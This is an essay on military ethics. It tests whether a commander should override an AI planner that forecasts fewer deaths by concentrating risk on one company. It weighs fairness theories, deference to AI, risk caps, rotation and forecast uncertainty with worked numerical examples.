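Geisslinger and colleagues do not specify the weights or the maximum acceptable risk. They think society should agree on them, and they plan to ask users what they prefer. On the hill, the soldiers' answer would depend on when the developer asked. If they voted on the weight for equality after learning which company would be exposed, nine hundred of them would know that a weight of zero was safer for them.

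## Overriding a better planner: the argument tested on one decision

Suppose an AI planner has forecast casualties more accurately than the commander's staff in every operation so far. For the hill, it recommends Plan Concentrated, with 30 expected deaths. The commander believes the forecast but prefers Plan Spread, with 40 expected deaths, because he objects to giving one company a 30% risk of death when he could give every soldier a 4% risk instead.

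### The commander's argument

1. Plan Concentrated adds 26 percentage points to the risk of each soldier in the exposed company, while Plan Spread adds only 4 to anyone else's.
2. A plan wrongs soldiers if it puts a large extra risk on them to spare each of the others a much smaller one, unless it prevents enough deaths to justify this.
3. Ten expected deaths are not enough.
4. Plan Concentrated therefore wrongs the exposed company.
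5. Plan Spread takes the same hill on the same day and wrongs nobody.
6. A commander should not choose a plan that wrongs some of his soldiers when he has one that wrongs none.
7. The planner's record is evidence about how many soldiers will die, but it is not evidence about steps 2, 3, 5 or 6.
8. The commander should therefore reject Plan Concentrated.

Someone who counts only deaths and an ex post contractualist both reject step 2, while an ex ante contractualist accepts it. Steps 3 and 5 are the weakest. The argument gives no threshold for how many deaths would outweigh fairness, and step 5 assumes that the soldiers who die under Spread have no complaint. Step 7 is much stronger, and the ministers of 1944 relied on something like it when they refused to redirect the flying bombs, although they did not dispute the forecast.

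### The case for following the planner

1. Plan Spread has ten more expected deaths than Plan Concentrated.
2. Nobody can name the extra dead in advance, but they will be particular people, and each will lose as much as a soldier who dies in the exposed company.
3. The commander is responsible for all 1,000 soldiers and has no personal stake in which plan he chooses.
4. He therefore owes a justification to those who would die under Spread as well.
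5. Sharing the danger equally does not justify choosing a plan that will probably kill more of them.
6. The commander should therefore order Plan Concentrated.

The figure of ten understates how many people could ask why the other plan wasn't chosen. About 36 of the 40 dead under Spread would come from the nine companies that Concentrated keeps out of danger. After the battle, their families will know that each of them would certainly have survived under Concentrated. The family of a soldier killed under Concentrated can say almost the same, since he would have had a 96% chance of surviving under Spread.

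The commander can tell the 36 families that he asked each soldier to run a 4% risk so that a hundred others need not run a 30% one. That is a good answer to give a soldier before the attack, but ex ante and ex post contractualists disagree about whether it is still good enough after he has died. A better forecast cannot settle that disagreement, because the planner has reduced only uncertainty about facts. Van de Poel (2025) separates this from moral uncertainty, such as whether a government should seek the greatest good or give weight to individual rights.

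### What the planner's record proves

The philosopher Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, gives the most direct argument against overriding. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players, partly through a move that expert commentators found unthinkable. Simpson expects planning software to recommend equally surprising courses of action. He points out that such a plan will almost inevitably make some soldiers safer at the expense of others. The commander can't know beforehand whether it is really safer overall. He can't find out afterwards either, because nobody sees what would have happened under the plan he rejected. (Historians still dispute what the stand at Calais achieved.)

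Simpson nevertheless concludes that commanders have a duty to comply when their military knows that the AI's plans achieve the objective better and with less risk. A patient may refuse an AI's treatment because no one can explain it, since the patient bears the extra risk, but a commander who rejected the AI's plan for the same reason would be putting his soldiers' lives at greater risk.

This is persuasive against a commander who rejects a plan because he finds it strange. But Simpson says that commanders must minimise the risk to their personnel. That could mean the total risk, which is lower under Concentrated, or the risk to the most endangered soldier, which is lower under Spread. His "softer" value is being able to explain a decision, whereas the exposed company objects to a greater chance of being killed. When discussing autonomous weapons, Simpson himself says that reducing the total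 risk is not enough if the weapons shift risk onto people who are not legitimate targets.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks when we should believe an AI that is more reliable than we are. One answer is that its output should replace our own reasons, because mixing in our weaker judgement only makes us less accurate. Lange prefers to treat the output as one strong reason among others. By default we should defer, but we should hold back in any of four situations:

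- The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the AI.
- There is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable authority disagrees.
- We have information that the AI plausibly did not consider.

If the planner's record is as good as we have supposed, none of these gives the commander a reason to doubt the forecast. But the first applies to the claim that saving ten lives justifies concentrating the risk, because nobody has validated the planner on that. So he should believe the figures of 30 and 40, but he still has to decide which plan to choose.

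If the commander rejects the plan and orders Spread, he is responsible for the extra deaths, just as he would be responsible for the exposed company's danger if he ordered Concentrated. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US defence department institute, argues that a commander who refuses AI that could reasonably reduce harm may be accepting avoidable harm for the sake of "moral safety".

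Some recent writers object to letting an AI decide even when it decides correctly. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that people whose lives will be altered by a decision are owed a human who makes it and feels its seriousness. She is mainly concerned with judges and doctors, who have duties to particular defendants and patients, and she treats autonomous weapons as a separate case. A commander has similar duties to his soldiers, but he can meet Susienka's demand by thinking hard and then ordering Plan Concentrated. He fails to meet it only if he tells the exposed company that the computer chose the plan. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) discusses this as "agency laundering", which means distancing yourself from a morally suspect action by blaming the algorithm.

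Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who teach at the US Army's staff college, worry in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* that an officer who keeps deferring to a planner may gradually lose the ability to notice what matters morally, even if every plan was sound. They draw on Aristotle, who thought that people acquire good judgement by exercising it. They add that an officer who routinely ignores useful tools may lack prudence. The risk of losing judgement is a good reason to make officers argue about plans in training, but a bad reason to reject this plan, since nobody could justify the resulting deaths to the soldiers' families by saying that the commander needed practice.

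Official rules may not help him much. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, published Australian doctrine does not yet set the standard for a commander who orders a strike on an AI's recommendation.

### Why this company?

In the original case, the exposed company is chosen only because it is nearest to the hill. Choosing it for another reason would not change the forecast, but could affect whether the choice is fair.

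| Why this company goes | Fewest deaths | Ex ante complaints | Fair treatment of equal claims | Equal concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is nearest | Concentrated | Spread | Counts against Concentrated | Depends on why it was there |
| The commander drew lots | Concentrated | Concentrated before the draw, Spread after it | Mostly satisfied | Satisfied |
| It is the most skilled | Concentrated, unless the army will need it later | Spread | Counts against Concentrated | Satisfied if skill is the real reason |
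| It has little political voice | Concentrated | Spread | Counts against Concentrated | Violated |

Drawing lots matters most to people who, like Broome, care about giving equal claims equal chances. It satisfies an ex ante contractualist only until the lots are drawn.

Soldiers' skills can affect which plan is better even for someone who cares only about the number of deaths. Suppose the company contains the army's only engineers, and each engineer killed leads to an average of half an extra death at the next river. Concentrated then has 45 expected deaths (30 on the hill and 15 at the river), and Spread has 42 (40 and 2). If the planner considered only the hill, the commander can reject its plan without appealing to fairness, because he has information it didn't consider.

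In the last row, the exposed soldiers are conscripts from a poor region whose families have no political influence. The total is still 30 and the largest complaint is still 26 points, so both ways of comparing the plans give the same results as before. But it is wrong to choose these soldiers because their families lack influence. The commander can check his reason by asking whether he would give the same order to a company from the capital.

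Passing this test may not be enough, because earlier commanders may have posted the company near the hill for the same bad reason. A planner that learned from their orders could repeat the pattern. The army guide that Ringquist and Thompson discuss lists historical bias as one of seven kinds of bias staffs should watch for. However, this objection does not particularly favour Spread. If another company could attack at the same risk, sending it instead would remove the discrimination without increasing expected deaths.

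### One death, ten or five hundred

Plan Concentrated has 30 expected deaths in every row of the next table. Only the gap and the size of the force change.

| Extra deaths under Spread | Size of force | Each soldier's risk under Spread | Largest complaint against Concentrated | Largest complaint against Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 3.1% | 26.9 points | 3.1 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 4% | 26 points | 4 points |
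| 500 | 1,000 | 53% | None | 53 points |
| 500 | 20,000 | 2.65% | 27.35 points | 2.65 points |

Even the mild aversion to inequality in Bovens's square-root formula is enough to favour Spread when the gap is one death, but it isn't enough when the gap is ten.

A gap of 500 deaths in the original force removes the conflict. The exposed company would face a 53% risk under Spread and only 30% under Concentrated, so all 1,000 soldiers would want the same plan. The conflict remains only if the army is much bigger, as in the last row. A strict ex ante contractualist would still choose Spread there, although 500 more soldiers would die. Frick would not, because he lets a large enough loss of life outweigh the strongest complaint. A numbers sceptic would permit either plan in every row except the third, where Concentrated is safer for everyone.

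Limited aggregation can require the commander to reject one extra death for the sake of fairness but accept 500, which is very odd. Suppose small complaints about risk count only if they are at least a tenth as strong as the largest opposing complaint. When the gap is one or ten deaths, the complaints against Spread pass this test, so he should choose Concentrated. In the last row, where the gap is 500, they are only 9.7% as strong, so they don't count and he should choose Spread.

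### Setting a threshold

Moderates think that fairness matters but can be outweighed by large numbers, so they need a way to decide when a number is large, and fairness itself doesn't provide one. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes Broome as saying that people with equal claims are treated perfectly fairly if they all get the same amount, however small. A 30% risk for all 1,000 soldiers would therefore be perfectly fair, even though 300 of them would be expected to die.

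A fixed limit, such as 20 extra deaths, would be easy to apply. But it would allow 200 over ten operations if the commander applied it to each one separately, and only 20 if he applied it to the whole campaign. A better method is to ask how many expected deaths elsewhere he would accept to prevent one in the exposed company. Call this number w, and let s be each soldier's risk under Spread. Choosing Spread prevents 100 × (0.30 − s) expected deaths in the exposed company and adds 900 × s in the others. The commander should choose it if

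900s < w × 100(0.30 − s),

which gives

s < 0.30w / (9 + w).

| Deaths accepted elsewhere to prevent one in the exposed company (w) | Highest acceptable risk under Spread | Largest acceptable gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0 deaths |
| 1.5 | 4.3% | About 13 |
| 2 | 5.5% | About 25 |
| 5 | 10.7% | About 77 |

The hill requires a w of about 1.38, and the case with 20,000 soldiers requires about 19. Unlike a fixed limit, w gives the same answer whether the staff plans ten identical hills one at a time or all together.

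Choices in simpler cases can narrow the range for w. Someone who would accept one extra death for equal risks on the hill must have a w above about 1.04. Tossing a coin to decide whether to save one person or five gives the one a 50% chance but lowers the chance of each of the five by 50 percentage points, a rate of five to one. Broome values lotteries but thinks the loss of life is too great in that case, so on this measure his w is below 5. The hill falls well inside that range, which explains why reasonable moderates could disagree about it.

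Defenders of weighted lotteries, such as Saunders (2009) in *A defence of weighted lotteries in life saving cases*, offer another compromise. *Absolute Fairness and Weighted Lotteries* (Tank, Wendler and Carstensen-Mainka, 2024) describes these lotteries as balancing comparative fairness with absolute fairness, which gives some weight to numbers. On the hill, 900 soldiers are safer under Concentrated and 100 are safer under Spread, so the commander could hold a draw that gives Concentrated a 90% chance and Spread a 10% chance. Before the draw, each soldier in the exposed company would face a 27.4% risk instead of 30%, and expected deaths would rise to 31. Both changes are a tenth of what choosing Spread outright would produce.

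### Ten hills

Over the campaign of ten hills described earlier, the case for Spread depends on who attacks each time.

| | Chance that an original member survives all ten | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Spread every time | 0.96¹⁰ = 66% | 400 |
| Concentrated, always the same company | 0.7¹⁰ = 3% in that company, 100% elsewhere | 300 |
| Concentrated, a different company each time | 70% | 300 |

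With rotation, the commander's argument fails at its first step if he applies it to the whole campaign.

The company whose turn has come could still object that its risk today is 30% instead of 4%. A good reply to the tenth company is that its soldiers stayed safe nine times because others took their turns. But the first company has not yet benefited and has to trust the commander to keep to the scheme.

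That trust is risky because rotation fails easily. If a company attacks twice, each member has only a 49% chance of surviving (0.7²), compared with 66% under Spread, so one repeat is enough to bring back the company's complaint.

Differences in skill cause a similar problem. Suppose the usual company would run a 30% risk, but each of the other, less experienced companies would run a 45% risk. Compared with Spread, rotation would then have more expected deaths (435) and leave nine companies out of ten worse off. A soldier gains from rotation only if his turn carries a risk below about 33.5%. Position matters too, because bringing a fresh company to the front may expose it to shelling on the way or give the enemy time to dig in.

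The war may also end early. If it ended after eight hills, soldiers who had already taken their turn would have had a 70% chance of surviving, slightly worse than the 72% under Spread. After nine hills, their chance would have been slightly better than under Spread. Drawing lots for the order of the companies helps. If the fighting stopped after five hills, each soldier's risk before the draw would have been 15%, compared with 18.5% under Spread.

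### Other ways to answer the exposed company

Before rejecting the recommendation, the commander can ask the planner a better question. A risk cap is the simplest change, and he can ask for the best plan under several caps at once. These answers are invented:

| Highest risk allowed for any soldier | Expected deaths in the best plan |
|---|---|
| No cap | 30 |
| 20% | 31 |
| 10% | 33 |
| 4% | 40 |

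In this example, most of the extra deaths come from the last step. A commander who thought 30% was unfair might find 10% tolerable, and that plan would cause three extra deaths instead of ten. If he had seen only the two original plans, he might have chosen one that caused seven more deaths than necessary.

He could also ask for volunteers, who would have little to complain about if they could easily refuse. A hundred volunteers from across the force might fight less well together than an existing company, but expected deaths would stay below Spread's unless their risk reached 40%. However, if the attack is in an hour, there is no time to find them, and soldiers will know who volunteered and who didn't.

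Extra protection is another possibility. A planner that had searched properly would already have proposed any protection that lowered total deaths, so adding more will usually require giving something up. Suppose moving the artillery would reduce the exposed company's risk to 20% but leave each of the other 900 soldiers with a 1.5% risk. Expected deaths would rise from 30 to 33.5. Sometimes only equipment is put at risk. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) describes a scenario in which an uncrewed ground vehicle helps save a wounded soldier, and argues that commanders can shift risk onto such machines. A planner told to conserve vehicles might have held these machines back.

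If the commander does send the company, he can promise to keep it out of the next attacks. This promise doesn't help the soldiers who die, but it gives the survivors some of what rotation would have given them.

### Whether the problem is the AI or its goal

One could argue that the commander has no disagreement with the AI, since it minimised expected deaths as instructed. Simpson explains that AlphaGo's developers told it to maximise its chance of winning regardless of the margin, so it would choose a 90% chance of a narrow win over an 89% chance of a large one. If the army had instructed its planner to account for who bears the risk, through a cap or a penalty, the planner could have ranked Spread first, and the commander would have had nothing to override.

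This seems largely right, and it suggests the army should correct the planner's goal before the next operation. A paper from the Institute for National Strategic Studies, part of the US National Defense University, similarly argues that ethical constraints work better inside a model's objectives than in occasional outside reviews. A commander who corrects the goal in advance also has to treat similar cases the same way. If he instead overrides the planner when he feels uneasy, he may protect a company he knows and let the planner expose one he doesn't.

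He could ask the planner to explain its choice, but that would not replace the correction. *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, from the same institute, points out that "data citation is not moral reasoning," because knowing which data an algorithm relied on does not tell us why the action is right.

The reply is that nobody can write down every relevant consideration beforehand. Ringquist and Thompson make this point about practical wisdom, which they think has to respond to particular circumstances. Perhaps the commander promised the exposed company a rest today, or the company lost a third of its soldiers on the last hill because another unit arrived late. The army could add rules about promises and recent losses, but the next battle would raise something those rules don't cover.

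This justifies keeping the power to override, but not every use of it, because a commander can also call a prejudice an insight he couldn't have specified in advance. He should at least be able to state his reason once he has noticed it, and to accept the same reason when it favours a company he likes less. Both the promise and the earlier losses would be easy to state. But anyone could have foreseen the objection that one company bears too much risk, so if the commander has to raise it on the morning of the attack, the army has probably set up the planner badly.

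Letting each commander supply his own values doesn't fully solve this. *Beyond Ethical Alignment (2025)* notes that an AI system meant to assist people's moral thinking can't correct bad principles if it only holds users to the ones they already accept. A planner that used the commander's own w would likewise be no fairer than he is.

### How sure are the ten deaths?

So far the commander has treated the forecast as exact. In *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks*, Burri (2022) gives reasons to be more careful. Her main example is walking a dog. A conscientious owner might find the national accident rate, but that rate describes a wider group rather than her own walk. She knows that her dog's breed and temperament, the lead and the crowded streets all affect the risk, and she can't measure all of their effects. Burri thinks a careful reasoner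 in that position would often refuse to give a precise probability.

The exposed company's 30% may have the same weakness. It could be the average loss for companies attacking similar hills, while this company is better rested than most but has just lost its captain. The planner's record may not remove this doubt, because its forecasts of total deaths over many battles can be accurate even when its figures for individual companies are wrong, if the errors cancel out.

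Burri allows that a rough figure can still show that a risk is above or below some threshold. If a friendly dog is on a lead in the countryside with an experienced owner, every factor suggests a lower risk than average. On the hill, the unmeasured factors point in different directions, but suppose they could change the company's risk by at most 10 percentage points. It would then be between 20% and 40%, still at least five times the 4% under Spread. But the difference in expected deaths would disappear if the company's risk were 40%, or if the risk under Spread were 3% instead of 4%. We can therefore be more confident that Concentrated is less equal than that it kills fewer people.

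That does not yet give the commander a reason to ignore the forecast. If the company's true risk is as likely to be 20% as 40%, its expected deaths are still 30. He needs a reason to think the error is more likely in one direction than the other.

The planner's search may supply one. Suppose it compares 300 plans that all really have 40 expected deaths, and its forecasts contain independent errors with a standard deviation of 3.5 deaths. The plan that looks best will then have a forecast of about 30, only because its error happened to be the most favorable. A planner can correct for this. The commander should check that it does by comparing forecasts with outcomes for the plans it recommended, since its overall accuracy could hide the problem. He could also ask for a new, independent forecast of the last two plans. If it put the exposed company's risk at 36% and left Spread at 4%, the gap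 would shrink to four deaths, and the w needed to justify Spread would fall from about 1.38 to 1.13.

Burri suggests that when we can't measure individual risks, we should generally follow rules based on data about a whole society and depart from them only when our circumstances defeat their purpose. Her example is a retired police dog handler who skips a compulsory beginners' course because she already knows what it teaches. An army could adopt a rule that no company leads two attacks in a row, after checking its own records to confirm that the rule doesn't lead to too many additional deaths. A commander could then break the rule when only one company could reach the hill in time, but he would have to explain his decision to the soldiers he sent twice.
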